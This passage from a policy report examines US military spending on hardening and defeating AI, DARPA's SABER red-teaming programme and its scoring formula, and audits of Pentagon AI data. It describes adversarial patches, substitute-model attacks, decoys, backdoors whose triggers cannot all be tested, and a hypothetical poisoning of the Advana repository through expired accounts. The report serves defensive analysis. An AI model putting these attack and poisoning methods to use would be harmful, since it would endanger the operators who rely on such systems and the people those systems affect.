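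Other hardening research was done outside these programmes. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) described DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, as the leaders in this field. It also mentioned work on robustness and resilience under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Pentagon's list has no line for IARPA, so a count based only on that list omits one of the two leaders.

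All of these efforts harden AI or study its weaknesses. Spending on tools to defeat an opponent's AI is even harder to find as a separate item. The closest visible spending is on stopping drones.

### The counter-drone money

The $14.4 billion for "Counter-Unmanned Systems" is by far the largest sum that could plausibly be called counter-AI. It is part of the 2027 mandatory request, which Congress has not approved. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists interceptors, fixed and mobile defences, and "specialty defeat systems". The whole sum would come to at most $58 million for each of the 250 or more sites it would protect.

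Little of this is clearly counter-AI, because most of it would also work against drones with no onboard AI. The "specialty defeat systems" might include something that blinds or confuses a drone's software, but the public description does not define the term.

The share could grow as drones change. Jamming the pilot's link doesn't stop a drone that navigates and picks targets on its own. Defenders would have to shoot it down or deceive its sensors and software, and deception would count as counter-AI under any reasonable definition. Some of the $14.4 billion might pay for that work, especially since the Pentagon calls the wider drone programme a "multi-year investment".

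Counter-drone defences may themselves use AI to tell a drone from a bird or to guide an interceptor, and an attacker could then try to fool the defence. Money for such equipment would count as spending on fielding AI, and the equipment would add to the amount of AI that needs hardening.

### The ratio under different definitions

Each row below divides a different measure of counter-AI funding by a different measure of autonomy or AI funding. Where the counter-AI money is part of the $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy in the 2027 mandatory request, the divisor excludes it. The divisor is then $88.1 billion without the counter-drone money, or $85.7 billion without both that money and the classified AI programme.

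| Counted as counter-AI | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two SABER awards, $8.6 million | Autonomy request for 2026, $13.4 billion | 0.06% |
| Two SABER awards, $8.6 million | Enacted money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2026, $225.9 million | 3.8% |
| Two SABER awards, $8.6 million | Research lines with "artificial intelligence" in the title in 2026, $111.6 million | 7.7% |
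| Classified AI programme, $2.4 billion | Rest of the 2027 technology and autonomy request, without counter-drone money, $85.7 billion | 2.8% |
| Counter-drone programme, $14.4 billion | Rest of the 2027 technology and autonomy request, $88.1 billion | 16% |
| Counter-drone and classified programmes, $16.8 billion | Rest of the 2027 technology and autonomy request, $85.7 billion | 20% |
| Counter-drone request for 2026, $3.1 billion | Autonomy request for 2026, $13.4 billion | 23% |

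The 0.06 per cent figure is the most striking but the least fair, because it compares two awards from a single research programme with a request that covers whole fleets of autonomous vehicles. The same $8.6 million is 3.8 per cent of what Congress gave the Pentagon's drone group that year, and 7.7 per cent of the research funding with AI in its title. The last comparison is between two amounts of research funding, but the larger amount leaves out most AI research, so 7.7 per cent is probably much too high.

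The classified programme, "AI-Enabled Deterrence", may or may not be counter-AI spending. The Department of War says only that it will accelerate "disruptive capabilities", which could mean disrupting an opponent's AI or developing new weapons that use AI. The programme's $2.4 billion is probably the same money as the $2.4 billion in the research list under "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", a line that had $3.3 million in 2026. Neither title suggests counter-AI.

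The figures of 16 to 23 per cent count every interceptor and jammer, including those that would work just as well against a drone with no AI. They are far too high as estimates of counter-AI spending, but they set an upper limit on what the visible counter-drone money could add.

### What the ratios leave out

All of these ratios could be wrong by a large factor, and most of the likely errors make counter-AI look smaller than it is.

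Multi-year awards are an exception. If the SABER awards pay for two years of work, only about $4.3 million counts towards 2026, and the lowest ratio halves to 0.03 per cent. The drone programme is also labelled "multi-year", so the Pentagon may spend the $14.4 billion over several years rather than all in 2027.

Spending on hardening within weapons programmes is probably a bigger omission, because it is not reported separately from the price of the system. If 1 per cent of the $4.5 billion request for collaborative autonomy went to resisting deception, that would be $45 million, more than five times the SABER awards.

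The Pentagon's descriptions do mention security elsewhere. In its mandatory request, the Pentagon asks for "trusted and resilient" supplies of computer chips. But its list of the foundations its new AI strategy needs includes only infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent, not security. Some programme managers will pay for hardening anyway, but the descriptions don't require them to.

Electronic warfare budgets could include work on defeating AI that isn't labelled as such. A signal that feeds false readings to a radar may also mislead the software that interprets them, even if the signal's designers didn't have AI in mind. The Army's eight electronic warfare budget lines received $454.0 million in 2026. If 2 per cent of that money produced tools aimed at enemy AI, that share would exceed both SABER awards. But counting the full amount as spending on defeating AI would be as misleading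 as counting all counter-drone money.

Classified spending on defeating or hardening AI could change the total more than anything else. Research listed only as "Classified Programs" rises from $37.2 billion in 2026 to $58.7 billion in the 2027 request. If one per cent of the 2026 amount ($372 million) went to such work, adding it to the SABER awards would raise the lowest ratio from 0.06 to 2.8 per cent.

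That total does not include every budget line with a hidden purpose. The Navy is requesting another $4.6 billion in 2027 for eight lines with code names such as CHALK CORAL and RETRACT MAPLE. These may have nothing to do with AI, but readers can't tell from the public list.

### Should the two amounts be equal?

Even a complete count would not show how much the Pentagon should spend, because fielding AI involves buying the same equipment many times, while much of hardening is research and testing whose results can be copied.

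Suppose, for illustration, that finding and fixing the software weaknesses in one type of drone costs $20 million, and that each drone costs $100,000. If the Pentagon buys 1,000 of them for $100 million, hardening costs 20 per cent as much as the drones. If it buys 100,000 for $10 billion, the ratio falls to 0.2 per cent, even though each drone has the same protection.

Hardening can therefore be good even when the ratio is low, especially if the denominator includes shipping containers and data centres. Konaev and colleagues similarly suggested reading their own totals more as a sign of priorities than as a financial measure.

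However, a fix is cheap to copy only between drones that share the same software and sensors. If the Pentagon bought many different designs, it would have to pay to test each one. It would also have to repeat the tests, because new training data can bring back an old weakness and opponents will look for new ones. If the $20 million paid for one year's testing of one design, testing ten designs for five years would cost $1 billion.

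The difference between cheap research and costly hardware applies less to defeating AI. An attack that works against one enemy model may be cheap to copy as software, but using it in the field can require thousands of decoys, coatings or transmitters. If the Pentagon were fielding such tools widely, their cost should eventually look more like that of other military equipment, though the spending could still be secret.

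### What survives the objections

The gap in visible funding remains. Drones, AI computing, electronic warfare and counter-drone research all have budget lines that Congress can follow from year to year. Hardening AI and defeating it have no such lines, so Congress has none to increase if it wants to expand the work. Counter-AI therefore fails the first of the five marks of maturity, a funded line with a recognisable name, however much the Pentagon spends on it elsewhere.

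Spending on hardening is also probably small compared with spending on fielding, though this is less certain. It would have to be $134 million, almost 16 times the SABER awards, to reach even 1 per cent of the 2026 autonomy request. Weapons programmes and secret research could easily include that much spending on hardening. But secrecy makes it difficult to harden AI on a large scale, because the methods have to reach the people who build the systems, including small drone manufacturers that may not know about classified techniques.

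Public figures are not enough to tell whether spending on defeating AI is large or small, because the $2.4 billion classified programme alone could contain a large effort or none.

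## How well can military AI be tested against deliberate attack?

In early 2025 the Pentagon had no established way to attack its own battlefield AI as an enemy would and measure the damage. Bastian (2025) wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist." Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER, the DARPA programme that aims to build the first team able to run such tests.

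SABER is under way, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results, so the public evidence on whether such attacks would work in war comes from older experiments and from Ukraine. Many well-known laboratory attacks work badly outdoors, though an attacker who can also hack into the system is much more likely to succeed. Russian forces are trying cruder tricks against machine vision, but nobody has publicly measured how well those work.

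### What the Pentagon lacked

Bastian described four gaps at the Pentagon. It had no adequate tools for attacking AI in the field, no procedures for using them, and no test ground where a team could combine physical, electronic and software attacks. None of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. Hardening therefore lacked both the fourth mark of maturity, a repeatable test method with facilities, and the red teams that belong to the third mark.

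Cybersecurity testing was much further along than AI testing. Bastian's slides show six phases from a 2020 Pentagon guidebook, starting with security requirements and ending with an assessment in which testers play the enemy. For AI, they show only three early steps: thinking about requirements, thinking about where attacks might come from, and isolated searches for weaknesses. AI had no equivalent of the phases in which testers attack a finished system.

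Bastian was recruiting contractors to fill this gap, so he had a reason to stress it. His claim is also narrower than it sounds, because companies were already red-teaming AI. He told SIGNAL Media that they concentrated on large language models and neglected the older kinds of machine learning that steer vehicles and recognise targets (SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). No method existed for attacking a complete military system under realistic conditions.

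An attacker can target much more of a complete system than the model. A drone's camera, for example, passes images to software that was trained on stored data, packaged, and sent to the aircraft over a network. Bastian identifies eight points along this chain where an attacker could interfere, from the scenery in front of the camera to the database of training images. A model that resists every doctored image could still fail if someone had corrupted its training data. Testing the whole chain requires people who understand cameras, networks, radio and machine learning. Bastian knew of no earlier work that had combined all these kinds of attack.

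### How SABER works

SABER divides the work among three teams. Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines them into a toolkit. Owners of existing AI-enabled vehicles and drones provide the targets. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and judges their effect. The contractors and the government team form the red team.

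The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out a 24-month schedule:

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | Exercise 1: slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination |
| 14–22 | Exercise 2: make small rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes |
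| 23–24 | Final documents and handover |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The later experiments add the contractors' new techniques.

These conditions are much harder for the attacker than those in most laboratory studies. The red team gets no passwords and no advance copy of the model, and nobody plants a weakness in the system. It also has to cope with weather, glare and a moving target. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says the experiments will vary the attackers' access, from full knowledge of the model to very little. That could show how much secrecy protects a model, which matters for any drone that an enemy might capture.

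An attack counts only if it works through the AI. The red team may hack into a vehicle to steal its model, or tamper with the model so that the vehicle steers badly. It may not take over the steering directly, because that would test ordinary cybersecurity.

SABER leaves out language models. DARPA focused on models that interpret sensor data because it expects near-term military systems to use them widely. That makes sense for vehicles and drones, but the Maven targeting system has already used a language model, and SABER will not test whether an outsider could manipulate such a model through a planted document. Swarms will probably get little attention too, even though the Pentagon is seeking $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. DARPA told bidders to assume that the test systems operate independently, although it might experiment with groups.

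SABER also does not include fixing the weaknesses. The red team will tell the systems' owners what it found, but unless the owners find the money and time for repairs, SABER could succeed completely and leave both test systems as vulnerable as before.

Two systems, a ground vehicle and a drone, also have to represent many others. Bastian argues that they differ enough in viewpoint, movement and sensors for the methods to carry over to new equipment. The ground vehicle will probably combine cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, laser ranging and radar, while the drone will probably have only cameras and thermal imaging. If the red team fools the drone much more easily, the ground vehicle's extra sensors would be one likely reason, but the comparison could not prove it because the two machines differ in so many other ways.

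### How SABER scores an attack

SABER combines an attack's effect, speed and cost into one measure of red-team effectiveness:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA scales T and C to run from zero to one, and the baseline experiment will determine the exact method. The three θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in a given operation. A strong, quick, cheap attack makes all three terms small, so a higher R means a more effective red team.

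Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, and the three weights are equal. In the first experiment the attack slows it to 16 km/h, so P = 0.8. The attack takes the maximum time and money, so T and C are both 1. The weighted average of 0.8, 1 and 1 is 0.933, which gives R = 1.07.

By the last experiment, the vehicle reaches only 8 km/h, so P = 0.4, and T and C have both fallen to 0.6. The weighted average is 0.533 and R is 1.88, a gain of 75 per cent. DARPA's goals are to beat the baseline by 10 per cent in month 3, 20 per cent in month 6 and 40 per cent in month 9, so this team would easily meet the final goal.

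Very different attacks can earn the same score, however:

| Result (equal weights) | P | T | C | R | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: vehicle loses a fifth of its speed | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | – |
| Vehicle loses three-fifths of its speed; attack is quicker and cheaper | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.88 | 75% |
| Vehicle still loses only a fifth; attack is quicker and cheaper | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 40% |
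| Vehicle stops completely; attack is as slow and costly as before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 40% |
| Attack has no effect but takes no time or money | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 180% |

Both attacks reach exactly 40 per cent, although one slows the vehicle by a fifth and the other stops it, a difference that would matter a great deal to a commander. In the last row, doing nothing gets the best score, which is absurd. Bastian's slides include a "feasible region" that may exclude such cases, but they do not define its limits. The testers could also avoid the problem by giving P most of the weight.

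R also measures the attackers' progress better than it measures danger to the system. A 40 per cent gain is easier to achieve from a weak baseline than from a strong one. By month 9 the team will have spent months studying the same vehicle, so some of its progress may come from practice rather than the new tools. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with these tools does better than one without them. Testing that properly would take a second, equally experienced team with only the old tools, which the published design does not include.

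Scores from the two exercises will not be comparable if DARPA changes the weights between them, as the solicitation allows. For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides also put the rate of failed missions in the numerator of P, so a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the score. Under the solicitation's definition, which avoids this problem, P is 0.5 if drones normally complete 90 per cent of their missions and complete 45 per cent under attack.

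Even with the right formula, a success rate treats all failures alike. A drone that turns back counts the same as one that strikes the wrong vehicle and kills somebody. R also leaves out whether the operator noticed anything wrong, although DARPA plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are.

The slides call 1/R a proxy for the operational security risk, but it is closer to a measure of safety because it falls as attacks become more effective. Anyone deciding whether to field the vehicle would learn more from seeing P, T and C separately, along with how much access the attackers had.

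### What has SABER found so far?

DARPA expected SABER to start in November 2025, but the first contracts came about three months later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official award notice, dates BAE Systems' contract to 1 February 2026. If the 24 months began then, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, with three of its four experiments due by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027.

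The most recent public news of the SABER programme came in May, when the software company Kitware (2026) announced that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The contract brings the publicly known awards to about $12.6 million. The announcement included no results.

Outsiders can learn little about how the tests are going from the lack of public results, because good and bad results would look the same to them. Everyone who attends the experiments needs a secret clearance, and contractors may publish only with DARPA's approval. There are good reasons for these restrictions, since a list of attacks that work against American vehicles would help an enemy.

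The likely target of the first exercise was close to service before the testing began. In a question to DARPA, one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's autonomous off-road driving programme, and DARPA did not correct the assumption. According to DARPA, RACER held its last experiment at the Army's National Training Center in California. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed on 14 January 2026 that the technology was ready for transition to military units. BAE Systems received its SABER award more than two weeks later.

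Soldiers may not yet depend on software labelled "ready for transition", so there may still be time to fix what the red team finds. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that ground vehicles need thorough red-teaming before the Army deploys them on a large scale. But DARPA chose systems that could enter service within one to three years, so some may be in use before the two-year programme delivers its final lessons.

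DARPA hopes the operational testing office and other organisations will take over SABER's methods. Until then, SABER is a research project with two test systems and can't check everything the Pentagon is buying.

### Do laboratory attacks work outdoors?

DARPA treats the results of laboratory attacks as an upper limit on what a real attack could achieve, and considers how close one would come an open question. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, is the most useful public attempt to answer it. Its models are now several years old, but the physical obstacles it describes remain.

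In one experiment, researchers took a simple image classifier that correctly labelled 73 per cent of a standard set of small pictures, then altered the pictures to fool it. They varied how much the attacker knew. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker without the model's design or training data, who had to build a substitute to practise on, still cut it to 18 per cent. Either result would make a targeting system unusable, and keeping the model secret helped the defender surprisingly little.

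Next they tried to hide a real object. A drone filmed a Jeep driving past buildings, foliage and open desert, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse object-detection software. The researchers gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patterns to the footage digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns sometimes kept the software from locating the Jeep correctly, but they stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from realistic distances.

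The two experiments suggest that access to the model matters less than access to its input. In the first, the attacker did great damage without any knowledge of the model. The attacker in the second knew the model but could not directly control the pixels, and achieved very little from any height.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated small radar reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The software's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 per cent. The score recovered to 56 per cent after they retrained the software on images that included reflectors. Reflectors show up as bright spots that a defender can find without AI, so they would have drawn attention to the vehicles.

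RAND's "Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence" concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that older forms of concealment are often cheaper and work better. A defender can also counter these attacks by comparing data from several sensors, or by running the same image through models trained for different scales.

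A pattern that fools an AI in one video frame will often fool it in the next, because consecutive frames look nearly identical. By one estimate, an AI would still recognise a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds even if an attack fooled it 99 per cent of the time, because video contains so many frames. That estimate treats every frame as an independent chance of detection, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

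The study is also less informative about small attack drones than about surveillance aircraft. A drone that hits a lorry has to fly through the last 30 metres, where a printed pattern is clearly visible. In combat in Ukraine, however, recognition software locks on to targets from an average of about a kilometre, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A small pattern would have no effect at that distance, so it would have to break an existing lock in the final seconds, and nobody has published a test of whether it can.

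The biggest omission is decoys. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between hiding real targets and creating false ones, but studied only hiding. False targets can work without fooling the AI every time, because they can overload the analysts who check its findings until they run out of time or start ignoring the system. RAND's reassuring conclusion therefore does not cover deception like that in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, where dummy guns drew real fire.

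### Hacking makes the other attacks easier

An attacker who breaks into the network can gain the control over a model's input that printed patterns don't provide. This is why the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee report for the Air Force, puts ordinary cybersecurity first. The committee found that the most likely dangers to military AI come from someone gaining cyber access to the data, the model or the software around it. It also found that attacks needing unrestricted access to the model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections.

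*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) supports this order of priorities. It warns that adversarial attacks described in academic papers may fail in the real world, and that a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical if the attacker can gain access.

Zhang and colleagues left network break-ins out of their experiments, partly because an intruder could do more destructive things than change a few pixels. That is sometimes true, but an intruder could well prefer to make a targeting system overlook one type of launcher. A defender would notice a crashed server, while the faulty targeting system may stay in use for weeks.

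The committee's chapter also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on the usual protections. In 2023 the Pentagon was applying its "zero trust" strategy only to its enterprise systems. This strategy keeps checking every user and device instead of trusting whoever is inside the network, and the committee recommended extending it to all Air Force AI. An opponent can also attack without breaking in, either by changing what the sensors see or by developing an attack on a model that is easy to obtain and hoping that it also works on the military one. RAND's classifier fell to 18 per cent accuracy under an attack built on a substitute model, which shows that the second method can succeed when the attacker controls the input.

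Backdoors limit testing more severely. The trigger could be almost anything, and the committee considered it infeasible to test every possibility. It suggested monitoring systems in use for sudden drops in performance. Testers would then plant and trigger a backdoor of their own to check whether the monitor detects it, but this can't show that the model has no other backdoors. A red team's failure to find a backdoor is similarly weak evidence that there isn't one.

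Hardening can also make the AI worse at its job. The committee observed that performance often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that nobody understood this trade-off well even on standard research data. Zhang and colleagues found that scrambling images before they reached the model made attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. A test that measures only resistance to attack could therefore favour a system that misses more real targets when it is not under attack.

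Most defences are also built against known attacks, and the committee found that they do not work against new ones. Even if a system passes a red-team test, that result will therefore go out of date as new attacks appear.

### Striped lorries and inflatable tanks

The war in Ukraine is the best place to look for real-world attacks on military AI, because both sides use drones with machine vision. Ukraine's long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, and AI takes over for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). An opponent could try to interfere with either the navigation or the target recognition.

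In the summer of 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply lorries painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* reported that experts interviewed by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty thought the paint was aimed at computer vision rather than human eyes. Models learn to recognise military vehicles partly from their usual colours and markings. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained in Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that striped lorries rarely appear in the training images, so the software may fail to identify them.

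For the Russians, the stripes have two advantages over RAND's printed patterns. They cover the whole vehicle, so a camera can see them from further away, and the Russians can paint them without knowing anything about the Ukrainian model. But they also make a lorry easier for a person to spot. If the experts are right about the stripes' purpose, at least some Russian units now worry enough about software to accept that risk.

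Photographs of painted lorries show only what the Russians are trying to do, and no published figures compare how often drones hit striped and plain ones. The Radionavigation Lab points out that people still fly most battlefield drones remotely. A pilot who sees a zebra-striped lorry on a supply road can steer into it. So DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings may still be right.

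Decoys have a longer record, though mostly of deceiving people. The Czech firm InflaTech has supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard tanks, and some modern decoys carry infrared and radar reflectors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's decoy tanks trick Russian forces* (2025). Zhang and colleagues recommended checking several sensors as a defence against printed patterns, but a decoy that resembles a tank in visible light, infrared and radar can mislead an automatic system that does this.

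The decoys may not need to be very good. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition create a need for medium-quality decoys, backed by other deception to make them believable. Even an advanced opponent has limited processing power and must work through jamming. A small drone also has only moments to decide, far less time than an analyst who can study a satellite image for an hour.

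CSIS, by contrast, reports that AI-powered software in Ukraine also counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Both claims can be true, since software and people make different mistakes. A model may detect that an inflatable tank has the wrong heat pattern but fail to recognise a real lorry because of its paint. A sensible test would compare a person, the software, and the two working together. The National Academies committee found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was not well understood, and SABER's two exercises will answer only part of that question.

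Ordinary errors make it harder to tell from combat evidence whether a deliberate attack on AI has worked. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* treats this as one of several reported glitches in the drone's targeting mode. If the pile had been a Ukrainian decoy, the same footage would have looked like a successful attack on AI.

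Tricks such as the stripes may also stop working quickly. RAND's model learned to cope with reflectors after retraining, and once Ukrainian developers add enough pictures of striped lorries to the training data, the stripes could even help the software find the lorries. CSIS notes that recognition models in Ukraine already need continual updates from the battlefield. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a software update could take hours and retraining personnel could take weeks. They could not estimate how long it would take to first notice that someone is fooling the AI, because that depends on luck and on how often anyone checks.

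## What have auditors and inspectors general found?

In four public reviews between 2020 and 2026, auditors examined how the Pentagon protects, governs and buys AI. They found weak passwords, overdue policies, unchecked data and vague contracts. They did not test whether an attacker could fool an AI system, so their findings are only indirect evidence of how well the Pentagon's AI is hardened against such attacks.

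GAO conducted one of the reviews, and the Pentagon's inspector general conducted the other three. The inspector general's office is called DoD OIG, or DoW OIG since the department took its second name. The office calls a recommendation "resolved" once officials have proposed an adequate fix, "closed" once auditors have verified the fix, and "unresolved" if officials have refused the recommendation or have not answered it adequately.

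### The Army's warning in 2020

The earliest review, DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), covered six AI projects, one each in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force and two at contractors. Auditors found ordinary security failures at all six. Two of the four services did not enforce strong passwords, and two did not monitor their networks for unusual activity. One contractor never scanned its network for vulnerabilities. At the Marine Corps site, the master key that bypassed the server room's electronic lock was lying on a desk.

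Some staff saw little need for protection. The Marine Corps project's chief analyst said there was no threat because the systems had no internet connection and he trusted the people working on them. An Air Force administrator argued that his project used only public data. That makes sense if the danger is theft, but outsiders can poison public data more easily than secret data. The auditors also worried mainly about theft, although they warned that an intruder in the server room could tamper with the machines.

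The director of the Army's AI task force raised the missing subject of adversarial attacks in his written comments. He pointed out that AI systems are open to such attacks and have weaknesses that ordinary information technology does not. He wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then coordinated the Pentagon's AI work, to develop protections with bodies such as NIST.

He also asked the Army to add "counter AI" to its rules on operational security, by which he meant protecting the data that Army units generate and accidentally give away to an opponent's AI. This is a mild form of defeating that AI, since it deprives it of information.

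In 2020, DoD OIG had a clear warning about adversarial attacks and treated it as a problem of secrecy. It told the man who gave the warning that a security classification guide for AI, which lists the information staff must keep secret, should address his concerns. It also told him to send his idea about the Army rules to the Army's policy office. RAND's experiment with an image classifier later showed that secrecy helps only a little.

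The auditors also found that the Pentagon had no reliable list of its AI projects, partly because officials disagreed about what AI was. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory classified one missile project as AI, while the project's manager called it autonomy. Without a list, nobody can check that every project has had a security test. The Pentagon agreed to review its AI projects twice a year.

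Officials accepted most of the other recommendations too. When the report was published, 23 of the 34 recommendations were resolved, three were closed and eight were unresolved. The Navy disputed the finding about physical security, and the auditors conceded that the Navy's project was not yet using Pentagon data. An undated DoD OIG page still lists three recommendations as open, covering passwords, network monitoring and locking up servers.

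### Who was in charge of AI?

In 2022 the Pentagon merged four organisations into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The inspector general's evaluators planned to examine both the office's policy work and how it bought and developed AI, but they found so much of the policy unfinished that they dropped the second part (DoD OIG, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024).

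The directive setting out the office's duties was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, as was the plan for carrying out the Pentagon's AI strategy. More than 60 official documents still named one of the four old organisations as their owner, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents.

The delay caused a dispute between the AI office and the Pentagon's chief information officer. The AI office was supposed to create "digital infrastructure" for AI, but the chief information officer is responsible for information systems and for policy on protecting them. The two offices disagreed about what the phrase covered, particularly for cloud systems that include AI. The evaluators treated this as a problem of overlapping duties and budgets. It could also have left both offices unsure which of them had to protect such a system from attack. Hardening would then have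 lacked the second mark of maturity, a responsible owner.

The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations. It sent the inspector general a finished plan, which closed the first recommendation. It denied that the missing plan had held it back, but it accepted as "credible" the finding that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefit of AI. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon then published the overdue directive.

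The second recommendation also called for writing a more detailed instruction and clearing out old documents. At least part of it was apparently still open in June 2026, because the inspector general included the 2024 evaluation in a new check on unfinished work.

By then the office reported to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The deputy defence secretary made this change in August 2025, according to CRS's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI. A research and engineering official therefore answered the inspector general's next and most detailed audit.

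### Advana's unchecked data

The Pentagon's AI office runs Advana, a data repository that gives military and civilian staff AI tools for analysing its data. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 other systems. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) covers the connections between Advana and the 387 systems that hold non-financial data, such as logistics and readiness records.

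The auditors tested 20 security controls from a NIST standard that Pentagon policy requires, and 15 passed. Ten of those passes were for having written policies and procedures. Five of the other ten controls failed.

The AI office had connected 78 of the 387 systems, or 20 per cent, without agreements on who was responsible for the data and its security. Another system, the Global Decision Support System, was connected in November 2021 but had no agreement until October 2024, after the audit had begun.

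Access was also poorly documented. Advana had 29 privileged users who could change the connections or affect how data moved through them, but the access forms for 26 did not support that level of access. Twenty-three forms lacked a signature, and 14 belonged to contractors whose access dates had passed, the earliest in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended these contractors' access, so some may still have needed it.

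The office did not check incoming data for basic faults, such as impossible values or the wrong format, and left that to the people who owned or used the data. Users of the three systems that the auditors examined closely had written their own checks, but nobody knows how many of the others have any. The office also did not automatically tell the owners of these systems when a transfer failed.

The auditors made 12 recommendations and classed ten as unresolved. MeriTalk reported that the office "did not agree" with those ten, but the public text shows only four outright refusals:

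| Pentagon's answer | Number | What the auditors recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, and the auditors accepted the plan | 2 | Process access forms properly; review ordinary users' access regularly |
| Agreed, but the auditors found the answer inadequate | 5 | Review privileged users; remove contractors with expired access; require up-to-date contractor forms; disable expired accounts automatically; apply the NIST controls or document the risk of not doing so |
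| Refused | 4 | Sign agreements for the 78 systems; check incoming data; alert system owners to errors; warn users that data may be wrong |
| Redacted | 1 | Review existing agreements regularly |

The Pentagon raised some reasonable objections. It said the access forms were four years old and that it had since automated the process. It also argued that the auditors had misunderstood Advana, which supplies tools for connecting to data but does not promise that the data is clean. Users write the code for most connections themselves, so the Pentagon said they should check the data they bring in. The people who know a logistics database best are likely to write better checks for it than a central office would.

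DoW OIG answered that the NIST standard makes the platform's owner responsible for ensuring that the checks exist, whoever writes them. DoW OIG's argument is stronger because the AI office already runs such checks on financial data, which independent accountants audit every year. The Pentagon wants to pass a full financial audit in fiscal 2028.

The refusal to warn users is the hardest to defend. The Pentagon itself told the auditors that every major source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data, and a banner saying so would cost very little.

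### Could an attacker poison this data?

The auditors worried that faulty data would mislead leaders, for example about how long it takes to refill munitions stocks. They also warned that outdated access increased the risk of "data manipulation by privileged users", which is close to poisoning, though they do not mention poisoning itself. The rest of the link between these weaknesses and poisoned AI is an inference, and some parts of it have better support than others.

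An attacker would first need a way to change the data. One possible route is through the expired contractor accounts. Another is to try to recruit or impersonate someone who builds connections to Advana. The Pentagon put the number of these people at more than 10,000 and argued that reviewing everyone's access would therefore be impractical, but having so many also gives an opponent more people to target.

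The false data would then have to go unnoticed. Even crude tampering could succeed where nobody checks incoming records. The auditors recommended checking length, format and acceptable values, but a record showing 400 missiles in a depot that holds 40 could pass all of those checks. The missing agreements may matter more, since someone who suspects a false record needs to know whom to ask about it.

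Existing errors in the data would also help an attacker, because if every major system contains mistakes, a deliberate change looks like another mistake.

Lastly, an AI model would have to learn from the altered data or rely on it. Suppose a model forecasts demand for spare parts, and for a year someone deletes half the failure reports for one helicopter component. The model would underestimate how often the component fails, and planners would order too few. Testing the model's software would not reveal the problem, because only the data was altered.

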